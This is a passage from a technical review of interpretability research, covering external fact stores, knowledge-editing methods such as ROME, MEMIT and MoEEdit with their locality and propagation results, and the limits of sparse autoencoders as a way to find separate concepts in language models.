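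Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. The lower bound assumes a model that can learn any combination of facts perfectly. Real facts are correlated, and when the researchers made members of a family share a birthplace and occupation, models needed fewer parameters. The upper bound assumes questions with fixed wording and a database that is always right. It proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't count the storage the database needs to hold the facts.

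In practice, training did produce such networks, and a lack of storage capacity does not seem to be the reason. Houliston and colleagues trained models with 60,000 to 600,000 parameters to answer through a database. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models learned that particular database and did badly on new ones. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked for any database. The researchers estimate that storing a fact takes eight parameters, which would give the largest model room for about 73,000 facts, so it learned the general method long before it ran out of room. Variety in the training data is a more likely cause than limited capacity. However, every training example contained queries, so the experiment did not test whether the models would look a fact up or answer from memory if they could do either.

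### Cheaper lookups are harder to read

The mask keeps the facts out of the weights, just as EMO's way of assigning documents to experts separated subjects. Efficient retrieval does not explain the separation, because using the external store takes more computation and time. In Zhao and colleagues' largest model, lookups raised the computation for training by 72% and the time per generated token from 9.5 to 21.1 milliseconds. The loss also includes no penalty for lookups.

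Attempts to make lookups faster have also made them less readable. Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM, which uses an internal vector as its query, with a version that writes each query as a question in plain English. Forming a query took 2.2 milliseconds with the vector and 28.6 with the written question, and lookups with the vector also found better answers. But unlike the question, the vector is as opaque to a reader as any other activation.

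The retrieved text is still readable, which helps explain mistakes. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved "Bob Woodward", who wrote a different book with that title from the one in the test question. In a sample of 45 wrong answers, 32 came from retrieving the wrong text, 12 from never querying for the right fact, and only one from misusing a correct result.

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the store with a network. It builds on the nearest-neighbour language model, an older design that saves its internal vector at every position in a corpus, along with the next word. To predict a word, the older model finds the saved vectors closest to its current one and favours the words stored with them. This gives every prediction a traceable source, but the store for a corpus of five billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes.

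Wei and colleagues trained a separate feed-forward network to produce the same predictions directly from the vector. Its loss was 40% a penalty for departing from the nearest-neighbour predictions and 60% ordinary prediction loss. The final probability of each word is

*p* = λ × *p*(memory network) + (1 − λ) × *p*(language model)

where λ sets the memory network's influence. With a billion parameters, the memory network takes up four gigabytes. It improved the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an existing language model, by an average of 12.3% in relative terms on five sets of questions, and it began its answers 2.5 times as fast as RAG.

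This greatly reduced the computation needed for retrieval, but it also removed the entries. Nobody can find Napoleon's birth date in the memory network and delete it, because the date is again spread across trained weights. The language model's own weights did not change, so any copy of the date they already held is still there.

### The network that remains

Moving facts out of a network is different from separating the concepts that stay. A model that looks up Napoleon's birth date must still represent Napoleon, recognise that a sentence needs a date and interpret the answer. If its directions for Napoleon and Wellington overlap, the mask does not help separate them.

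Co-LMLM's query loss pushes some vectors apart, but each vector stands for a whole question. The vector for "When was Napoleon born?" has to differ from the vectors for "Where was Napoleon born?" and "When was Wellington born?" The model could do this by adding a direction for the person to a direction for the relation, which would keep the two concepts separate, or by using an unrelated vector for each combination. Only the first method would extend easily to new combinations, so training may favour it, but the loss does not require it.

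Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues measured whether the remaining features are cleaner. The packing account is consistent with either result. With fewer facts to represent, the other features might overlap less, or the network might use the freed space to represent more features and overlap as much as before.

Scores on general language tests are inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues' largest ordinary model scored 37.7%, and its counterpart with lookups scored 37.8%. The corresponding scores for Feldman and colleagues' models were 55.0% and 55.1% after training on web text, and 41.8% and 40.6% after training on Wikipedia alone. Any capacity freed by storing facts externally therefore brought no clear gain, though random guessing scores 30.7%, so small improvements would be hard to see. Houliston and colleagues found that forcing pretrained models to memorise up to 50,000 new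 facts lowered their scores on a test of everyday reasoning, especially in small models, while teaching them to use a database hardly affected those scores. This suggests that facts in the weights can interfere with other abilities, but the damage came from fine-tuning after pretraining and may not occur when a model learns its facts during pretraining.

A direct test would compare two networks of the same size trained on the same text, one with lookups and one without. Researchers could choose concepts that both networks must represent, such as "person" or "date", and measure how well single neurons detect each concept and how much changing one concept disturbs the others. The test would also need a third network whose loss left out the same number of ordinary words, because learning from fewer words could itself change a model's features.

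## When one fact is edited, what else changes?

An engineer who wants to correct a fact in a network's weights, rather than in an external store, has to calculate which weights to change and by how much. The result directly tests separability. If the network stores the fact apart from others, the edit should leave unrelated facts unchanged (edit locality). If the network also rereads the fact from the same place whenever a question depends on it, the edit should change every answer that follows from it (edit propagation).

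### Rewriting one fact in the weights

The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. A subject such as "Eiffel Tower" activates some of the layer's neurons, and this pattern of activity is the key *k*. The layer's output matrix *W* turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value *vₑ* that would make the model give the new answer, and then changes *W* so that the subject's key *kₑ* produces it:

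new *W* = *W* + (*vₑ* − *Wkₑ*) (*C*⁻¹*kₑ*)ᵀ / (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*kₑ*)

The first bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. The rest of the formula determines how much of that change reaches other keys. The matrix *C* records which patterns of activity are common in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change's effect on those patterns.

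Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its output has one entry for "Paris" and one for "Rome". The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8). *W* has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so both keys produce (1, 0), meaning Paris. An editor wants to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, so *vₑ* is (0, 1). Text about the Louvre is common, which gives *C* the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). The formula changes the rows of *W* to (0, 1.14) and (1, −0.64).

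| | Eiffel Tower: Paris, Rome | Louvre: Paris, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| After an edit that ignores *C* | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| After a ROME edit | 0, 1 | 0.91, 0.09 |

The two keys overlap by 0.6, so the edit that ignores *C* also makes the model place the Louvre in Rome. ROME preserves the Louvre's location in Paris, though not perfectly. It protects common keys more than rare ones, so the worst damage should fall on rare facts whose keys resemble the edited fact's key.

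MEMIT, a successor from the same group, changes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖Δ*K*₀‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where *K*₁ holds the keys of the edited facts, *V*₁ the values they should produce, and *K*₀ a sample of keys from ordinary text. The first term rewards successful edits, the second penalises disturbing other text, and the third keeps the change small. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that have almost no effect on the keys in *K*₀. Zhang and colleagues report that MEMIT can edit tens of thousands of facts, but also that large batches or long sequences of edits readily cause unintended changes elsewhere.

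### The usual scores, and what a success proves

Researchers usually score an editing method in three ways. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded, and specificity is how often it still answers correctly about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre. On CounterFact, a common set of false facts used to test editing methods, an edit counts as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Unedited models score 12 to 15% because they already give some of the false answers a higher probability.

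*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, for individual facts, whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer predicted success well, but the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to the prediction. The success of ROME's edits is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that causal tracing had found where the model stored its facts.

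Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at any of many depths can outweigh what the model retrieved elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at one location can override a fact, but the original may still be intact in another part of the network.

### Ripple effects

If the edit leaves the original fact intact, questions that rely on it indirectly should still get the old answer. None of the three usual scores would detect this, because even the reworded prompts ask for the edited fact directly.

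Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit teaches a model that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also conclude that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. Methods that changed the weights often failed to produce such conclusions. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar problem with questions that depend on a chain of facts. When the edited fact was one step in the chain, models that had accepted the edit mostly answered as if it had not been made.

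The format-specific components and second copies of facts in dense models could explain this, as could a failure to recognise an entity the model has inferred. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a pretrained model because nobody knows how it stores the facts.

### A thousand edits in a row

Work on mixture-of-experts models shows progress in keeping edits local. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the MEMIT objective so that each expert has its own change, weighted by how much the router uses that expert. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 50.

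| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, unedited | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, unedited | 11.8% | 14.7% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning | 83.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MoEEdit | 95.9% | 44.1% | 81.1% |

After 1,000 edits, scores on neighbouring facts had fallen by only about three points. But gpt-oss-20b gave the new answer to fewer than half of the reworded prompts, so the editor had mostly changed the model's responses to particular wordings.

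Experts also add another way for an edit to spread. Changing an expert in one layer alters the vectors that reach later routers, which may then select different experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning left only three or four of the eight active experts unchanged in later layers, even on unedited facts. Gu and colleagues kept between seven and eight unchanged by removing the part of each edit that would affect a sample of other text, as AlphaEdit does.

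In *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that experts do not store facts independently. They compared an editor that treats the experts as unrelated blocks with one that changes them along shared directions. The second editor did better on reworded prompts in two Qwen models (83% against 70%, and 68% against 54%) but slightly worse in gpt-oss-20b (38% against 41%). It also lowered specificity by four to six points in the Qwen models, so its gains on rewordings may come partly from making broader changes. Neither group tested propagation.

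The depth of the edited layers also matters. In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) restricted edits in the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B to one third of its layers at a time. They trained small additions to the attention weights, known as LoRA adapters, instead of using ROME, and made up to 512 edits in sequence.

| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
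| 9–16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17–24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Edits to later layers took hold more often but disturbed other facts much more. These figures are generous, because Shi and colleagues tested each fact immediately after its edit, before subsequent edits could damage it, and the training loss directly protected the neighbouring fact used for the specificity score. Even so, they had to restart 5 of the 114 runs because the model had begun to produce degenerate text. A fact edited in the last third of the network may also arrive too late for the model to use as the first step in answering a multi-step question, but they did not test this.

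### The same edit in four networks

Finding out why some edits propagate requires networks that differ in how they store and reuse facts. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained four such networks on Wang, Yue and colleagues' invented world of about 40,000 facts. All four apply 12 layers to each token, but two have 12 different layers and the other two run the same three layers four times. One network of each type also has a shared memory.

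The memory consists of 128 small experts, and a router picks two of them at each reading. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each layer has its own experts, but this network reads from the same 128 at three points in the forward pass, so a fact it reads early is available again later.

Suppose the network has learned that Ann works for Acme, that Acme is in Oslo, and that another company, Birch, is in Lima. Niu edits the first fact so that Ann works for Birch, then asks which city Ann's employer is in. The edit has propagated only if the answer changes to "Lima", not to some third city.

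The edit itself is a simplified form of ROME. Niu finds the expert that dominates when the network answers the direct question about Ann, and within it the single most active neuron. The edit changes only that neuron's row of output weights:

new row = old row ± α × *d*

where *d* is the direction from "Acme" to "Birch" in the weights that turn vectors into words, and the sign matches that of the neuron's activity. Niu raises α until the direct answer changes. The networks without a memory have no such expert, so there Niu changes the output weights of a few neurons, four by default, in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

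| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 1% (0–3%) | 81% (71–96%) |
| Three layers, run four times | 13% (4–30%) | 86% (78–92%) |

The table gives the average share of two-step answers that followed the edit, with the range over five training runs in brackets. Every run with a memory did better than every run without one. In models with a memory, the loop made little difference, and the gap between 81% and 86% could easily be chance.

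These rates count only edits that changed the direct answer. Every edit did so in the networks without a memory, but only about nine in ten did in the networks with one. Counting the edits that didn't as failures to propagate lowers the two averages to about 75% and 78%, which hardly affects the comparison.

Other interventions on the looped network with memory suggest why its edits propagate. For each fact, one expert supplied 93 to 98% of the memory's output. When Niu suppressed that expert at every reading, recall of the fact fell to 17% on average, while suppressing a different expert had no effect. For every fact tested, the network used the same expert whether the fact answered a direct question or was the second step of a longer one. So the network had one main place for each fact and used it for both kinds of question, as the shared-store account predicts.

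However, this network still recalled 33% of its facts with the memory switched off, so the memory did not hold everything. The looped network trained without a memory recalled 99.8%.

### Facts that share a site

By the usual measures, the edits in the looped network with memory were very precise. An edit changed 1.5% of the answers on a set of 50 unrelated facts, and about 0.1% on random facts the network was confident about. In the two networks without memory, edits changed none of the answers on the 50 facts. Niu doesn't report this figure for the 12-layer network with memory.

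But the 40,000 facts are split among 128 experts, about 312 in each, and the edited fact's neighbours in the same expert changed much more often. Changing one row altered between 6 and 30% of the sampled neighbours, depending on the training run. Neighbours were more likely to change if their internal vectors resembled that of the edited fact, with 5% of the least similar changing and 50% of the most similar.

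The low average for random facts is consistent with this. If 15% of an expert's 312 facts change, that is about 45 facts, or 0.11% of the 40,000. An edit can therefore damage dozens of facts and still score almost perfectly on a random sample, because the sample will include few facts from that expert. Facts that share an expert may not be related in any way a person would recognise, so someone checking the edit by hand might also miss the damage.

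Changing more rows made the side effects worse. Changing all 320 rows of the expert altered 78 to 92% of the neighbours, but the direct and two-step answers followed the edit about as often as when one row was changed.

Niu also trained a coarser memory with 13 experts, each holding about 3,000 facts. Propagation fell only from 86% to 78%, still far above the networks without a memory, while the share of unrelated facts that changed rose from 1.5% to 4.7%. Fine divisions in the memory mainly improve locality, while propagation needs much less precision as long as the network returns to the same site.

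### Other explanations for the gap

The plain network's 1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike the other three, that network never learned to combine facts that had not been combined in training. Niu therefore tested propagation on familiar types of combination that the networks already answered correctly. The plain network may well have memorised "the city of Ann's employer is Oslo" as a separate fact. If so, it does not use the fact about Ann's job to answer the question, and no edit to that fact could change the answer, however well the editor located it.

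The looped network is a better comparison because it can combine facts, yet only 13% of its two-step answers changed to match the edit. The edit may have been made in the wrong place. Niu studied the memory in detail to find the best place to write, but made no comparable search of the looped network's own layers. Editing a few neurons in a feed-forward layer may change the direct answer even if the fact should be changed elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed at a place that has little to do with where the model retrieves the fact. Niu acknowledges the gap and does not claim that the looped network has no better site. One of the network's five runs reached 30%, so a better search might find a site that gives a higher rate.

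The difference in network size is a smaller concern. Judging by their dimensions, the plain network and the looped network with memory both have about 86 million parameters, but the other two differ considerably. Five runs per network are enough to establish a gap this wide, but not to rank the two networks with memory. The facts are also random, all of the same kind, and worded only one way, so the experiment cannot show whether an edit would carry over to other question formats. Edits to dense language models often fail to do so.

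Niu trained a version that could serve as a control. Its memory was a single feed-forward layer, read three times, with no router or experts. It learned to combine new facts in all five runs, but Niu did not edit it. If edits to that network also propagated, rereading alone would be enough for propagation. If they did not, dividing the memory into sites would matter for propagation as well as for locality.

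### Writing new facts into Engram rows

Engram tables provide a different test because their rows are numbered, but a network finds them by wording. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained four small Engram models (178 million to 1.2 billion parameters) and wrote personal facts into them, such as the name of somebody's doctor. These facts were new, so no older version conflicted with the edit.

The last words of a prompt such as "my doctor is" select about 16 rows. Li adjusts those rows by gradient descent until the model continues with the right name. In the largest model, this raised the gate at that position from 0.02 to 0.99, so editing the rows also switched on their lookup. The model's internal vectors did not change at any other position in the test sentences.

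For comparison, Li trained a LoRA adapter on each person's facts. The adapter raised the loss on unrelated text by 1.78 bits per byte, more than tripling it, while the Engram rows raised it by 0.00005. The adapter is a weak baseline, since Li trained it for 1,500 steps per fact, and the comparison does not include ROME or its successors. But the near-zero increase from the rows is good evidence of locality even without the comparison.

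The edits did not propagate. Li stored 63 pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex". The model recalled 99.2% of the individual facts. On questions that needed both facts in a pair, it answered 90.6% correctly when the question happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% when it did not, as in "where does my doctor work?"

This failure is expected from the table's design, since the name "Patel" never appears in the question. Niu's router instead picks experts based on the network's internal state, which can contain an entity that the text has not mentioned. However, Li did not test whether these small models could combine two facts learned in pretraining. If they could not, the failure is partly due to the models rather than the table.

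Rewording a prompt causes problems for the same reason, unless the new phrase ends in the same words as the old one. Writing separate rows for each expected wording solved this, with 96.9% correct on reworded prompts, but it created more copies to update.

The rows also interfered with each other when there were many. With 1,000 facts in one person's table, the model's first choice was right only 35% of the time, compared with at least 98% when each fact had its own rows. Each model reads its table at two layers, and the same effort that gave perfect recall at the later layer gave only about a quarter at the earlier one. Li attributes this to the layers above reworking whatever an early edit adds.

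### Cheap access or repeated use?

Reading an Engram row takes about as little computation as reading a stored fact can, and edits to these rows stayed local but did not carry over to questions that joined two facts. Low retrieval computation is therefore not enough to make edits propagate. Less computation did not bring better propagation in Niu's networks either. Edits propagated better in the 12-layer network with memory than in the plain network, although the network with memory uses more computation per query because it does everything the plain network does and also reads the memory three times.

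The number of readings also affected whether a looped network learned to combine new facts. When Niu let the network read its memory only once per query, it did not learn to do this in any of five runs. With two readings it learned after about 165,000 training steps, and a third made no clear difference. A looped network with no memory also learns to combine new facts. Adding a memory that can be read only once may prevent this by moving facts out of the layers that the loop repeats, which leaves the second step without access to them. Niu did not measure how the number of readings affects the way edits propagate.

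Repeated use is not sufficient either, at least with the edits that Niu tried. The looped network reuses all its layers, yet 87% of its two-step answers did not follow the edit. The edits that propagated well were in networks that had an identifiable site for each fact, found that site from their internal state, and returned to it.

Retrieval that takes less computation may still help with locality. Niu's settings suggest that the fine and coarse memories have the same total size. If so, each of the 13 large experts is about ten times as big as one of the 128 small ones and takes about ten times as much computation to read. Edits were cleaner in the fine memory. But reading it takes less computation because it is divided more finely, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of less computation from the effect of finer division.

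None of these networks was penalized for each read. They went back to one store because they were designed with one. If each read were penalized, a network could skip one by learning the answer to a common two-step question as a separate fact, as the copying account predicts. Editing either underlying fact would then leave that answer unchanged.

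## Can sparse dictionary features show whether concepts are separate?

An edit tests separability for one fact at a time, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the concepts that a network represents at a given layer, each with its own direction. *RouterInterp* used such a list to explain how routers choose experts. If retrieving with less compute separates concepts, the lists for efficient networks might differ from those for other networks. But an SAE may find distinct features even when the network does not keep its concepts separate, because training rewards it for finding sparse, distinct features.

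### What an SAE's training rewards

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of another network, whose own weights stay fixed. The SAE turns each activation vector *x* into a long list of strengths *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*)

rebuilt vector = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *b* and the directions *d*, which each have length 1 and together form the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a guess at one of the network's features. Training minimises

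loss = ‖*x* − rebuilt vector‖² + λ × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

where the first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity. In a common variant called TopK, the SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries with 73,728 entries for a model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 entries active at once.

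To see what this loss favours, suppose each token in the toy case has one or two of the three features (city, instrument and tax). A dictionary with one entry per feature describes the network correctly. But if the SAE computes each entry's activation with a plain dot product, it rebuilds a token with only the city feature perfectly and a token with both city and instrument at only half strength.

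Now add an entry for each pair, such as "city with instrument" along (0.5, 0.87). The six directions are 60 degrees apart. If the SAE doubles each dot product and subtracts 1, exactly one entry is active for every token. With λ = 0.1, the losses are:

| Features present | Three entries: strengths | Loss | Six entries: strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | City 1 | 0.1 | City 1 | 0.1 |
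| City and instrument | City 0.5, instrument 0.5 | 0.35 | City with instrument 1 | 0.1 |

Even with the ideal strengths of 1 and 1 for the pair, the three-entry dictionary would have a loss of 0.2, so training leads to the six-entry dictionary instead. Each of the six entries has a clear name and never interferes with the others, although the network has only three features, which do interfere.

The "city" entry in the larger dictionary also fails to activate whenever an instrument is present, so anyone using it to find cities would miss some. Researchers call this absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example in which a general entry for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. In a related problem called splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general entry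 with several specific ones, so the number of concepts a network seems to have depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

SAEs can also miss features that are separate. Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs reproduced roughly two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real networks, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary could therefore have a feature for "capital city" but none for a minor poet's birthplace, even if the network gave each its own direction.

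### Random networks and random directions

Researchers can check what a dictionary reveals about a network by training one on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on both versions.

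To score a dictionary entry, the researchers had a language model describe it from examples, then marked tokens in new passages and asked the model which markings fitted the description. In the largest Pythia model, entries from the random networks scored about as well as entries from the trained one, but in the smallest they scored lower. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

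A random network can produce readable entries because it still turns "piano" into much the same vector each time, and "piano" is rare. An SAE can pick out that vector, and a language model can easily describe it. This separation is trivial, since the network has learned nothing about pianos.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each entry's activity spread over tokens. Entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about average readability scores, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks.

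Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the dictionary partly random. In one version, each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction). On the model Gemma-2-2B, this dictionary scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one.

However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still learn a lot. It can have a cosine of 0.6 with something unrelated to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The stricter version, which fixed every direction at random, is more informative. It reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal dictionary, so learning the directions clearly helps to reconstruct activations. But when the researchers used the single best entry to detect a concept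 such as sentiment, both kinds of dictionary gave the correct answer about 70% of the time. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The single-neuron scores that Herbst and colleagues report for experts have a similar weakness.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a network had one definite set of separate features, SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the feature and between the directions that rebuild the vector. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries, and smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of entries appeared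 in only one run.

Some of these unshared entries were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that an entry is a basic unit of the network, because another run may divide the same activations differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The 75% average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 entries), and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that rebuild the vector.

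The unstable entries also contributed less to the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, still harmed the predictions much less. Although the individual unstable entries changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs had found different sets of directions for that region.

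As a remedy, they also propose pooling the entries from several runs, keeping those that recur most often and briefly tuning the resulting dictionary. The new dictionary rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary one and was more stable. That makes it a better tool, but stability does not show that the entries are the network's own features. In the toy case, the incorrect six-entry dictionary could reappear in every run because its loss is lower than the correct one's.

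### Comparison with plain probes

An SAE might still be useful if its entries made concepts easier to find. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained some probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations and others on the 16 or 128 SAE entries that differed most between the two answers.

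To avoid crediting SAEs for chance wins, the researchers chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. A ready-made list of concepts should help most when examples are scarce, one answer is rare, or some labels are wrong. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in the first two conditions and did worse than a plain probe in the third.

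An earlier report from other researchers found a small advantage for SAEs when it used each dictionary entry's strongest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. Their SAE probes beat plain probes on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token and on 19.6% when they used the whole text. That share fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text.

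This is evidence against the dictionaries more than against the network. A plain probe can succeed only if the information is in the activations, and the SAE probes used the same activations after the dictionary had split them into features. Scores rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant, so newer designs had not clearly solved the problem.

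The company Guide Labs instead builds named concepts into the model during training. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts between the main network and its output. The company labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to predict these labels as well as the text. Each concept adds separately to the score of every possible next token, so a person can read or change its contribution. The model scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

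The separation in Steerling-8B comes from the labels and the added loss. Neither its separation nor EMO's comes from easier retrieval. Steerling-8B's concept layer also sits after the main network, which may still mix concepts internally. Part of the prediction passes through concepts without human labels or bypasses the concept layer.

### Changing one attribute of a city

The SAE test most similar to fact editing uses the RAVEL benchmark. As a model processes the word "Paris", researchers replace some of the active SAE entries with their values for "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. Training selects which entries to replace. The score averages how well the chosen attribute changes and how well the others stay the same.

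Korznikov and colleagues report a score of 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal dictionary at most settings. Changing nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the chosen attribute and succeed completely on the others. Replacing everything about Paris would also score about 0.5. The dictionary is therefore slightly less than halfway from a useless edit to a perfect one. A dictionary with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and one whose directions were kept close to random ones scored up to 0.78.

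So the country can be partly changed without changing the language, but learned directions do not seem essential for this. Training can search tens of thousands of entries for a combination that works, so finding one does not mean that "country" has its own entry. Single neurons may even do better, since Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that SAE entries were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts in GPT-2.

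The test also changes activations at the word "Paris" and leaves the weights unchanged. In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, the early layers add many associations to the subject's vector at once. Country and language could be fairly separate in that vector even if they came from the same weights, so a good RAVEL score would not mean that an engineer could edit one stored fact without changing the other.

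A brief search found no test of whether the same entries control a fact in different question formats. The nearest evidence concerns a phrase in different languages. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that a language model labelled "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at separating English sentences that contained the phrase from those that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not respond to the French for "living room" at all.

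The dictionary entry covers an English phrase rather than the whole idea a person would recognize. The network itself may be less divided than the dictionary, because plain probes generally performed better than SAE probes when the researchers changed the language or style of the examples. To test facts in the same way, researchers could find the entries that, when replaced, make the network complete a sentence as if Paris were in Japan. They could then make the same replacement in a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement and a question in French. If only the completion changed, the network might hold separate copies of the fact, or the dictionary might have split one feature by format. Repeating the test with a direction found without an SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

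### Concepts that form curves

Everything so far assumes that a concept is a single direction, but some are not. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that varied in only one way, such as the day or the temperature. The vectors for the days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving a vector gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly.

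Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), so its component along Monday's direction is 0.62. This overlap reflects the fact that the days are neighbours, whereas in the earlier toy case such an overlap was an error. Removing the Monday component from Tuesday leaves (0, 0.78), which points closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Monday therefore cannot be changed without affecting other days, although the whole circle might be separate from other concepts, such as colour.

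An SAE could represent the circle with a few entries that together cover its plane, or with one entry for each day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations and found that they mixed the two approaches, using many more entries than the shape required. When the concept was calendar years, some entries responded to a decade and others to a final digit, which made them active once every ten years.

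The labels can then fail to show the concept. Goodfire, an interpretability company that also took part in the Llama study, gives an example in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. A curve arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. The labels of the 23 SAE entries that rebuild this curve include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about statistical correlation, but none mentions rhyme.

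Bhalla and colleagues point out that curves may also explain some of the disagreement between runs, because a circle can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. They propose grouping entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labelled examples, but they consider it unreliable because many entries respond to a mixture of things. It is also unclear how much curves matter for facts, since some facts, such as a year of birth, fall on a scale, but others, such as the link between Paris and France, have no obvious place on one.

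### Dictionaries for dense and sparse networks

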